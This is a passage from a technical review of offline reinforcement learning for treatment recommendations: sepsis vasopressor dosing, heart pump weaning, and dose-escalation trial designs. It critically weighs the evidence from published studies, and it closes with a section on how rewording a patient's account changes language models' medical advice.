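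In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. They simulated patients under several learned policies and plotted the simulated states alongside the recorded ones. Under CQL, many simulated patients ended up outside the region that the records cover. The plot reduces 13-dimensional states to two dimensions, which can distort distances, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

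Their remedy is a "guardian", a classifier that judges whether a state and action together resemble the records. They train the policy using a model of how patients change over time, and keep the discounted number of simulated steps that the guardian rejects below a limit. Because the limit covers the whole course of treatment, the policy has to avoid an action that is acceptable now if it is likely to lead to situations unlike those in the records. The full method also has separate limits for low blood oxygen and low urine output, since the records may include dangerous treatment.

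| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Stepped up treatment when the patient got worse | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79% | 13% | 4.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 31% | 5.5% |
| Full method without guardian | almost 0% | 50% | none available |
| Full method | 55% | 45% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.3% |

The third row shows the clearest result. Without the guardian, a policy optimised inside a learned model of patients almost never recommended the treatment that clinicians gave. The guardian raised agreement to 55%.

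The mortality figures are much weaker evidence. Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in mortality compared with clinicians' treatment, but no patient received the recommended treatment. Errors in the estimate are a likelier explanation than so large a benefit from changing how fluids and vasopressors are given. Adding the guardian to CQL raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%. The guardian may have ruled out some good treatment, or the 4.9% figure may have relied on simulated patients for whom the estimate was unreliable.

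### Distance from the nearest records

Counting records works when the number of distinct states is limited. If a state is 13 continuous measurements, almost every patient is unique, so almost every count is one. A developer can instead use distance to similar records, as Laroche and colleagues did in a simple form for the helicopter.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, calls a version of this "geometric pessimism". For each recorded combination of state and action, the method calculates the average distance to the ten nearest others. The 30% with the shortest average distances keep their full reward, and the rest lose an amount that grows with distance. The method calculates these penalties once, before training, so it avoids the heavy computation that CQL needs at every step. Wanjari added the penalty to implicit Q-learning, an existing method that learns by estimating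 the value of recorded actions only.

On a simulated hopping robot, the average score rose from 80 to 99 (100 is expert level), and the standard deviation between runs fell from 22 to 5. Results for two other robots barely changed. On sepsis records, overall agreement with clinicians fell from 69% to 64%, but agreement in the last few steps of treatment rose from 75% to 86%. Wanjari considers this a sign of safer treatment in critical moments. But the last steps include those of patients who died, and matching what clinicians did in those cases isn't necessarily good. The reported improvement over clinicians is also weak evidence, because it comes from the model's own value estimates.

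Wanjari proves that a large enough distance penalty prevents overestimation if the true value of treatment changes smoothly with distance. This assumption is doubtful near a toxic dose, where a small increase can do serious harm. The proof also concerns combinations outside the records, while the precomputed penalties apply only to recorded ones. In practice, the method reduces the influence of isolated records, including any that show a rare treatment working well.

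### Changing only a few coefficients

Even a policy that stays close to current practice can be hard to check if it differs slightly in thousands of ways. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, addressed this by limiting how many parts of a policy change. Their policies are simple formulas in which each measurement, such as heart rate, has a coefficient that raises or lowers the probability of treatment. They first estimate the coefficients b that describe standard care, then choose new coefficients β to maximise

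estimated value − λ × Σ |βₖ − bₖ|

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, a large enough λ leaves most coefficients almost exactly at their standard-care values. A doctor then needs to examine only the few that have changed.

They tested this on about 4,700 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The decision, based on nine measurements, was whether to give a vasopressor for the next 15 minutes, and the reward was blood pressure at the end. Only the coefficient for blood pressure changed. The estimated average final pressure rose from 57.5 under standard care to 59.9, just short of the 60 that vital organs need.

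However, the new coefficient is odd. Clinicians were more likely to treat patients with lower pressure, as one would expect. The suggested policy largely removed that preference, and without a penalty the method would have reversed it. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that patients with low pressure from sepsis may respond differently to the drug than those with low pressure from blood loss, and the data didn't identify the cause. The reward was also too simple because it counted higher pressure as a benefit and ignored organ damage and death. The same fault might have gone unnoticed in a black-box policy, so the method was useful here even though its recommendation was doubtful.

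The 2023 work didn't provide confidence intervals for the new coefficients. Without a penalty, the best policy always treats or never treats a given patient, which pushes the coefficients towards infinity. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2026) adds a KL penalty to keep the coefficients finite and extends the method to a series of decisions. It also splits the patients into two groups, using one to choose which coefficients to change and the other to estimate their values. Using the same patients for both would make the chosen change look more certain than it is.

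Blood pressure was again the only coefficient selected. Its value was −0.07 under standard care (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.02) and 0.13 under the suggested policy (−0.14 to 0.40). By these estimates, each standard deviation of higher blood pressure lowers the odds of treatment by 7% under standard care and raises them by 14% under the suggested policy. But the intervals overlap and both include zero, so it is unclear from the data whether the new policy should differ from standard care at all. *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, 2026) improved the uncertainty estimates for coefficients near their standard-care values by accounting for the selection step. This makes it easier to see how certain each change is as λ varies, but it doesn't strengthen the blood pressure result.

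Relative sparsity makes a change easier to inspect, but changing even one coefficient can affect every patient. A reviewer therefore also needs to know how many recommendations the change alters and for whom.

### The price of staying close

If clinicians never used a treatment, these methods have almost no way to identify it as better, and more records from the same clinicians won't help. SPIBB keeps the treatment's probability at zero, the CQL penalty becomes infinite, and the guardian is likely to reject the treatment as unfamiliar.

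Mistakes in current practice also persist where data is thin. If a state has only 15 records in total and the threshold is 20, SPIBB copies everything clinicians did there, including treatment inertia. Patients with rare conditions therefore get the least improvement, although their doctors may also have the least experience treating those conditions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how good the baseline is. In Laroche and colleagues' tests, SPIBB did better than ordinary learning when the baseline was good, but worse when the baseline was poor. A developer who knows that current practice is bad could consider a trial of the option the model ranks highest.

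SPIBB can also become less restrictive over time if the hospital retrains it on new records. In the three-dose example, the highest dose keeps its 3% share, so it would reach 20 records after about 570 more patients. The ceiling variant could cut that share to zero after three deaths, and the hospital would then learn nothing more about the dose. Laroche and colleagues suggest that this variant may be the wrong choice when data arrives in batches. The hospital would also stop learning about the highest dose if the software showed doctors only the most likely dose, because no patient would receive the highest dose unless a doctor overrode the advice.

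## Limiting dose changes in systems that recommend treatment

A policy that stays close to the treatment decisions in hospital records can still recommend going from no norepinephrine to 0.786 mcg/kg/min, because the records contain some similar changes. Developers who want smoother treatment have to limit the size of dose changes directly. They can penalise large changes during training, leave them out of the model's options, or block them when the system is in use. Researchers have so far tested these approaches almost entirely on records and in simulations.

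### The AI Clinician

Much of this work builds on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on records of 79,073 more from other hospitals. It chose a dose of each treatment for every four-hour period and was trained with a reward for survival and a penalty for death. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of clinicians' treatment at 56.9 and the learned policy at 84.5. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians.

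They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a useless policy could pass the same test. If a policy never recommended a vasopressor, its doses would exactly match clinicians' doses for patients who never needed one, and differ most for patients on high doses, who are the most likely to die. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern for both their original policy and the modified one, so we can't use the test to tell which policy is better.

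### Counting the largest jumps

Jia and colleagues looked for one-step changes from no vasopressor to the top dose band or the reverse, the largest their model could make. The table shows how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one.

| Policy | Patients with the largest change | Time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
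| Modified policy | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The modification cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%, but it was still three times the clinicians' figure.

No patient received the recommended doses, so the policies' recommendations were based on conditions that reflected what doctors had actually given. If a doctor had followed the first recommendation, the patient's blood pressure four hours later would probably have been different, and so would the next recommendation. The 35% is therefore good evidence that the original policy was erratic, but it doesn't predict how many patients would have had a jump if doctors had followed that policy.

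A follow-up paper, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), examines the model in its clinical setting and lists 19 possible causes of a sudden vasopressor change. Only five concern the model's design and training. The others include a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error and a doctor who accepts a sharp change too readily. A smoother model would not prevent a kinked line, so a hospital would still need pump alarms and bedside checks.

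### The two modifications

The first modification added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step to the model's features. The original features already included the vasopressors a patient had received, so the model had some information about the dose. But nothing in its training made a jump worse than a gradual rise to the same dose.

The second modification added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

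λ × max(|change| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and "change" is the dose the model rates highest minus the dose in the previous step. The calculation uses the median dose of each band, so going from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the limit of 0.75 by 0.036. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it isn't penalized or included in the table. A policy could therefore start a patient in the lowest nonzero band and move to the top band four hours later without the change counting as abrupt.

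The penalty also has zero slope almost everywhere, so it can't guide training there. Training adjusts a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. Suppose the model rates the top dose at 9.0 and a low dose at 8.0. Raising the low dose's rating to 8.1 leaves the top dose in first place, so the penalty doesn't change. It disappears only when the low dose is rated above the top one.

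This makes it hard to explain the drop from 35% to 7.9%. The new feature may account for most of it, since it helps the model separate patients whose dose has just changed from those on a steady dose. Two training runs can also produce different policies by chance. Jia and colleagues tested the modifications only together, so their results can't show what caused the drop.

A penalty in the reward would avoid the problem, because it directly lowers the value the model learns for a jump. It would also be easier to discuss with doctors. In this model's reward, survival earns 30 points more than death. If the penalty were 1 point per jump, the model would recommend a jump only when the jump was estimated to save more than about 3 extra patients in 100, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards.

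### Was the lost benefit real?

The original policy's estimated gain over clinicians was 3.74 points, and the modified policy's was 0.91. Avoiding most of the jumps therefore eliminated about three quarters of the estimated gain.

By the same conversion, the 3.74-point gain would mean about 12 more survivors per 100 patients if it came entirely from survival. In the group used to develop the AI Clinician, which came from the same database, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. On that assumption, the original policy would have cut the death rate to about 6% just by changing the doses of two existing treatments. Komorowski and colleagues note that recent attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. Rewards for lower lactate and less organ failure may account for some of the gain, but much of it was probably an error in the estimate.

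The original policy was also more exposed to such errors because it departed further from clinicians' practice. The evaluation could have missed harm from the jumps themselves, too. A patient whose dose has just gone from 0 to 0.786 gets the same forecast as one who has been on 0.786 for hours, unless the state distinguishes the two well.

The dose bands can make a change in dose look larger or smaller than it is. A rise from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses into the top band and counts as a change of 0.516, while a rise from 0.46 to 1.0 stays within that band and counts as no change.

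The four-hour steps may matter even more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), whose method Jia and colleagues adapted, defines the vasopressor action as the maximum dose in each four-hour window. Some of the clinicians' 57 cases were therefore probably gradual increases at the bedside, but the model learns from them as if the patients had received the high dose at once.

The model's advice has the same ambiguity. "0.786" could mean the rate to set on the pump now, or the highest rate the patient is likely to need in the next four hours. The second meaning would make the recommendation much less dangerous, because a nurse could start low and stop raising the rate as soon as the patient's blood pressure was adequate.

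The modified policy looks like the better candidate for further testing, because sudden vasopressor changes have known harms and most of the benefit it gave up is doubtful. But some of that benefit may have been real, particularly for patients who need a high dose quickly.

### Penalising dangerous doses instead

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous decisions for the AI Clinician. Whether a decision counts as hazardous depends on the patient's present condition, not on the previous dose. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

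| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, much fluid already given | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

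The AI Clinician made the first, second and fourth of these decisions less often than clinicians did. The difference for the third was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI Clinician 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. The retrained version therefore made 12% fewer than clinicians, a modest improvement, and the original version had already achieved more than half of that reduction.

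These results need not contradict those of Jia and colleagues, who found that their learned policy changed doses much more abruptly than clinicians did, because the two studies measured different things. Starting norepinephrine at 0.786 in a patient with low blood pressure is abrupt, but it is not one of the four hazards. Leaving a patient with very low pressure untreated is one of them, but it involves no dose change, so a test for sudden changes would miss it.

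The two kinds of safeguard can conflict. If a patient on 0.7 develops high blood pressure, Festor's penalty favours leaving the highest dose band at once, while a strict limit on dose changes would keep the patient on too much of the drug for longer. A system with both rules needs a way to decide between them, such as allowing larger dose changes when the patient's blood pressure is dangerous.

Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated at a high rate, but this was probably not all treatment inertia. Festor and colleagues warn that the data probably include some dying patients whose doctors had deliberately left it untreated. Clinicians were also more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. The retrained model recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly for some of these cases. Starting a small dose early can reduce treatment inertia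 without a large change in dose.

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the clinicians' policy at 0, the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and the retrained one at 90. They point out that the retrained model would be expected to score lower because its reward includes the new penalties. The 99.5 is harder to accept because, if the maximum is still 100, as it was in 2018, nearly every patient would have to survive. The counts of hazardous decisions are more trustworthy, since they only require comparing each recommendation with the patient's recorded condition.

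### Choosing a step instead of a dose

A developer can prevent large dose changes by having the model choose from a limited set of changes to the current dose. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, tried this for patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. The model could leave the dose alone or change it in multiples of 0.05 mcg/kg/min, up to a maximum of either 0.1 or 0.2. It also decided whether to give vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The model's input included the current norepinephrine dose, which could not exceed 0.5.

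With a maximum step of 0.1, raising the dose from 0.05 to 0.5 takes at least five decisions, and with a maximum of 0.2 it takes at least three. Unlike a penalty, this limit applies to every patient, even in an emergency and however highly the model rates a larger change.

Zou and colleagues trained both versions with different strengths of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value of actions that are rare in the records. The table shows each model's own estimate of its gain per decision over clinicians.

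| Strength of the conservative penalty | Maximum step 0.1 | Maximum step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.103 | 0.511 |
| 0.0001 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.254 |

Without the penalty, the larger step appears five times as good. A very weak penalty almost eliminates that advantage, which suggests that the 0.511 score came mainly from overrated actions. The model that produced this score recommended vasopressin 97% of the time, compared with 39% for clinicians, and its norepinephrine choices matched theirs only 12% of the time. But the larger step scores higher again at the strongest penalty. The settings list only one random seed, so chance could explain this uneven pattern.

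Zou and colleagues report that their methods more than tripled the improvement in expected reward over a model with continuous doses. That result comes from models that choose directly among five or ten dose bands, with no limit on the change from one decision to the next. The final comparison omits the stepwise models, which do limit that change, so we can't tell from it whether the limit makes outcomes worse for patients.

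### Weaning patients from a heart pump

When a heart is too weak to supply the body, doctors can insert a small pump to help it. As the patient recovers, they turn the pump down in stages. The manufacturer suggests going down two levels at a time and checking the patient after each reduction. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents CORMPO, a method for recommending the pump level, from 2 to 9.

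CORMPO's reward includes a penalty for changes of more than two levels and a bonus for lowering the level while the patient is stable. A separate term depends on how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and pump level:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (τ − log p)

Here p is the estimated density of similar records and τ is a threshold. Combinations with few similar records lose reward. The change penalty limits how far the pump level moves from one hour to the next, and the density term limits how far the policy strays from the records. However, combinations above the threshold gain reward just for being common. If doctors often leave the pump too high for too long, this bonus will favour doing the same.

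The researchers trained a simulator on records from 379 patients and ran each policy in it for six simulated hours at a time. CORMPO scored 0.69 for the patient's condition and 0.018 for abrupt changes, while the doctors' decisions scored 0.56 and 1.79.

The second result is hard to interpret because the paper defines the score in two ways. A score near zero is what a doctor would want if the score counts only changes of more than two levels, but if it counts every change, 0.018 means that the policy almost never adjusts the pump. Tumay and colleagues note that a score of 0 is undesirable, since the level has to come down eventually. CORMPO's score for successful weaning was better than the doctors' (0.173 against 0.053), but a model that imitated the doctors scored 0.345.

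The simulator is also least reliable where mistakes would be most dangerous. The records include few unstable patients on a low pump level, and so little data on what happens when weaning goes too fast. The pump maker Abiomed partly funded the research.

### Checking each recommendation before it appears

A filter can check a trained model's recommendations and replace any that break a rule. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) added a filter to a model that had already learned to avoid violations. They used four constraints based on sepsis guidelines. Without the filter, the model's violation rate was 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. The filter changed about 21% of the model's decisions and reduced the rate to 0.41%.

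A hospital can inspect a filter's rules, change them without retraining the model, and use them with any model. A limit on dose steps would be easy to add, as long as the filter receives the patient's current dose.

But a filter can interfere with a plan that made sense without it. Suppose a model recommends no vasopressor now because it can give 0.786 in four hours if the patient gets worse. A filter that limits increases to 0.1 allows the wait but blocks the later jump, so the patient goes four hours without the drug and then gets only a low dose. A model trained with the same limit could learn to start earlier. Applying the limit in training as well as in use is therefore safer.

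The survival results give no reason to think the model treats patients well. It achieved 78.4% survival on ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from records of about 17,000 patients. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which introduced the simulator, reports 78% survival for treatments chosen at random and 88% for the best possible policy.

This simulator is also unsuitable for testing limits on unusual doses. If a treatment has 20 or fewer records in a given state, the simulator uses the average result of the more common treatments instead. A very high dose that would kill the patient can therefore look no worse than an average one, and the test doesn't show the benefit of a filter that blocks it. Choudhary and colleagues say nobody should use the simulator to guide medical practice.

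### One level at a time in cancer trials

Early trials of cancer drugs have long used step limits. The investigators choose a series of increasing doses and give the lowest to a few patients, often three. They count the severe side effects, then decide whether to raise, keep or lower the dose for the next group. They want to find the dose at which an acceptable share of patients, such as 25%, have severe side effects.

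Many of these trials forbid skipping a level when raising the dose. If the second level looks safe and a statistical model estimates that the fourth is best, the next group still gets the third. Nobody in the trial has yet received the third or fourth level, so the model's estimates for both are extrapolations. Treating a group at the third level provides data to improve them.

The rule limits the change in dose from one group of patients to the next. A person who joins at the fourth dose level gets that dose straight away. The rule therefore protects against a wrong estimate, but not against the body's reaction to a sudden change. Norepinephrine carries both risks, so a similar rule for a sepsis system would have to limit changes in each patient's own dose.

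Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, compared several trial designs in simulation. The continual reassessment method, which fits a curve of side effects against dose and can move more than one level at once, gave 28.5% of patients a dose above the safe limit. Three conventional designs that move at most one level at a time gave 27.1% to 29.3% of patients such a dose, so the step limit made no obvious difference. But the designs also differ in other ways, and the main simulated curves were smooth, which suits a method that extrapolates along a curve.

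Yuan also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that could move only one dose level at a time. When its reward included a penalty for each severe side effect, the policy gave 18% to 19% of patients an unsafe dose. Without the penalty, it gave 32% to 36% of patients an unsafe dose, even with the same step limit. With the penalty, however, the policy identified the correct dose in about 56% of trials instead of 60%. A policy limited to small steps can still lead many patients to a harmful dose if its reward doesn't penalize harm.

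### The lack of prospective trials

The studies by Jia, Festor, Zou and their colleagues used only patient records. CORMPO, the runtime filter and Yuan's trial designs were tested in simulations. None of them shows what happens to patients when a doctor follows the advice.

Testing a model on records from more hospitals helps, but it can't correct for information the records leave out. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used data from 3,608 patients to learn when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, then evaluated the resulting rule on 10,845 others. The model made a decision every hour, which avoids some of the problems of four-hour steps. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%, and at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20 instead of 0.37). Patients whose treatment matched the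 model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but doctors may have had reasons for their decisions that weren't recorded.

The AI Clinician's developers first showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors, then planned a study in which it would run in real time in four intensive-care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), describes an observational study with a target of 64 participants, due to finish in June 2023, and lists the study's status as unknown. A study of that size and type could test whether the system works on a ward, but not whether it saves lives. There appear to be no published results from the study, and no randomised trial of any vasopressor dosing system trained in this way.

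A trial could test the step limit by giving every patient's doctor advice from the same model and randomising whether the system limits the size of each dose change. The limit might lengthen the time patients spend below their target blood pressure, but it should reduce the number who develop disturbed heart rhythms, so the investigators could compare both outcomes.

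## What an abrupt recommendation reveals about the model

A limit on dose changes treats all jumps alike, although some are right and others come from a fault in the model or its data. Suppose a model recommends 0.04 mcg/kg/min of norepinephrine at noon and 0.786 at four o'clock. The patient may have got much worse, but a blood pressure sensor may have slipped, or the new recommendation may be based on three unusual records. Before acting on it, a doctor needs some idea of which of these happened.

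### Six causes of a sudden change

| Cause | Typical signs | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the patient | Several related readings have moved together | Examine the patient |
| Faulty input | One reading has moved and the others haven't | Repeat the measurement |
| Options rated almost equal | The advice flips while the readings barely move | Compare the gap in ratings with its likely error |
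| Overrated rare action | A big lead for an action with few records | Count the records of that action in similar patients |
| Unfamiliar state | Few similar patients, whatever their treatment | Measure the distance to the nearest recorded patients |
| No memory of the last action | The same advice whatever dose the patient is on | Change the current dose in the input and run the model again |

The signs in the first two rows are the easiest to check. A patient whose circulation is failing usually has low blood pressure along with a faster pulse, rising lactate and less urine, whereas a sensor fault tends to affect one reading. For example, if the pressure sensor on an arterial line sits 20 cm too high, it reads about 15 mmHg too low, so a healthy average pressure of 70 appears as a dangerous 55.

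Missing data can have the same effect as a faulty reading. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) carried each patient's last known value forward and used the population average when there was no earlier value. In such a system, a patient's first lactate result replaces the average and can change the advice even though the patient's condition has not changed.

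An abrupt recommendation can also have more than one cause. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and has one recommended action for each, so a slight rise in lactate can move a patient into a neighbouring group. If the recommended action there is overrated, that slight rise produces a large and poorly supported change in the advice.

### Options rated almost equal

If a model rates a dose of 0.04 at 8.00 and a dose of 0.786 at 7.99, a slightly faster pulse may reverse the ranking. The recommended dose then rises nearly twentyfold for a gain that the model estimates is close to zero.

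Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the top-rated action changes while a model is learning. They trained two kinds of agent on Atari games and found that a single update changed the top-rated action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top-rated action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. The first agent makes about ten million updates in training, so its top-rated action in an average state changes roughly a million times.

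Much of this churn does nothing to improve the policy. In Pong, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states after the agent had stopped improving. Close ratings explain part of the churn, since it fell substantially under a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. Schaul and colleagues think the main cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where learning about one state also alters the ratings in all the others. Churn dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model.

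A hospital would normally use a finished model, whose ratings no longer change, but its advice can still depend on when developers stopped training. If the figures for games carried over to medicine, stopping one update earlier would change the advice in 5 to 10% of states. A jump can also appear when the hospital installs a retrained version. Churn is a much less likely explanation for abrupt recommendations from the AI Clinician, which stores a separate value for each action in each of its 750 states. In small test problems, methods that store values this way had very little churn.

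Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, reduced churn by penalising changes in the network's outputs for a separate batch of states at each update. Scores usually improved in games and simulated robot tasks. The penalty also helped most of the time when agents learned from fixed records. In one task with a simulated robotic hand, the average score rose from 81 to 100 and the standard error over twelve runs fell from 13.5 to 2.0. In two of six maze tasks, though, one of the two versions of the method scored worse than the original agent. Tang and Berseth also point out that PPO's clipping applies only to states in the current batch, so an update can stay within the limit there and exceed it in other states unnoticed.

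Steadier advice isn't necessarily better, because a network's wrong ratings can be as stable as its right ones. Churn in the ratings can even help during training, because it makes an agent try different actions. In Schaul's experiments, performance often collapsed when the agent had neither churn nor any other source of variety in its actions.

We have a particular reason to expect close ratings in sepsis. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The predictions were about as accurate with randomly shuffled doses as with the real ones. The differences between clinicians' doses may have had little measurable effect, or the models may have failed to learn it. Either way, a system that ranks treatments from such records has little evidence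 for telling them apart, and many of the gaps between its ratings will be noise.

### Random seeds and missing treatment history

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a sepsis model many times on records of 7,956 patients, varying one design choice at a time. When they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters, the resulting policies had similar estimated values but recommended quite different mixes of vasopressor doses. A developer therefore couldn't use the estimates to choose between the policies, and one version might recommend a jump in a patient's dose where another would not.

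Leaving out past treatment had a larger effect. Without it, the model recommended a vasopressor at every time point, and its average recommendations rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids. Lu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Patients who have already been heavily treated benefit less from further treatment, tend to do worse, and are less likely to be given more. A model that can't distinguish them from untreated patients associates their deaths with giving less treatment, and so overestimates the benefit of giving more. Three earlier neural-network systems for sepsis also left out treatment history.

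Dividing the records into four-hour instead of one-hour periods also made the model recommend vasopressors 40% more often. Some changes with no medical meaning affected the recommendations too. When Lu and colleagues replaced the network that summarises a patient's history with another standard type, the new model recommended fluids significantly more often. They conclude that no single policy of this kind deserves much trust by itself, and suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same under many reasonable settings.

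Lu and colleagues also compared the models with clinicians by severity of illness. The models recommended vasopressors for the least ill patients five to seven times as often as clinicians gave them, and rarely recommended the maximum doses that clinicians commonly gave the sickest. The researchers suspect that the models were extrapolating to actions that are rare in the records for such patients. A jump to a high dose is therefore especially doubtful for a mildly ill patient, as is a sudden recommendation to stop treatment for a gravely ill one.

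### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Critics of sepsis models often say that the models favour rare actions because the estimates for those actions are noisy. Park and colleagues attribute this argument to a critique of the AI Clinician by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In Park and colleagues' summary, clinicians' usual actions in severely ill patients have consistently low estimated values because many of those patients die, while a rarer action may have a high estimated value based on little data. A model that chooses the action with the highest estimated value for these patients is therefore subject to the optimizer's curse.

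Jeter and colleagues write mostly about a different fault, in how the AI Clinician's developers scored policies. The developers' method gives most weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy's advice. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get no vasopressor and all survive, while the other 20 are severely ill, get one, and half of them die. Clinicians score 90% survival. A policy of never giving a vasopressor matches only the 80 mild cases, so it scores 100%. Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of giving no drugs outscored clinicians in most of the developers' 500 runs, which they thought absurd. They argued that a policy can get a high score by differing from clinicians in the hard cases, because deaths in those cases then hardly count against it.

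They also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For hours, it recommended no treatment for one patient whose average blood pressure was below the usual minimum of 65 mmHg.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this version used a different group of patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves nothing about the AI Clinician. The chart was also strange, since the clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski's team agreed that the scoring method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. But the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians do, so the team saw no sign that it had exploited this weakness.

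They reported that they had excluded actions with few records from the model's options. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is a good answer to the objection that the system recommends things nobody does, but a weaker answer to the argument about noise. The development data had about 17,000 admissions averaging 14 time-steps each, or around 330 records per state, so 5% of an average state is only about 16 records. With so few, an estimated survival rate can easily be wrong by 12 points. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, clinicians had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

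The reply therefore resolves the concern about the single chart, but the scoring problem remains wherever the policy and the clinicians disagree, as they often do when a recommendation is abrupt.

### Language models and irrelevant details

A language model can change its medical advice because of how someone describes a problem. Suppose a patient reports the same symptoms to a chatbot on Monday in a calm tone and on Tuesday in a frightened one. If the advice changes from staying at home to going to hospital, the change looks like a response to a worsening illness.

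In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs to see someone in person, or needs a test or referral. They rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or more uncertain. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the language was more colourful.

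Because some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 and 14, while physicians gained 0.8. This selection somewhat favors the physicians, because it removed the cases in which their majority had changed. But the models' losses probably understate how often their advice changed, since changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

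Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, found a similar weakness in 12 smaller open models. They had the cases in 1,000 exam questions retold in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work worries and the other by family and tradition. The models made 26% more errors with the patients' versions. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says they don't see phantoms or spirits. Most models gave the right diagnosis when the text read "no hallucinations", but with the patient's wording most of them chose a dementia known for causing hallucinations.

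The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often included extra details, such as home remedies, so the voice may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was about as large in cases with few extra details. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. It halved when the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone, although the model sometimes invented details in the summary.

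GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models are small, so newer models may well be more consistent. Developers can use the method of these studies to check any model. Before acting on a sudden change in advice, they can have the system answer again from a reworded version of the same facts. If the advice changes back, the patient's condition probably didn't cause the jump.

### How suspicious a jump should be

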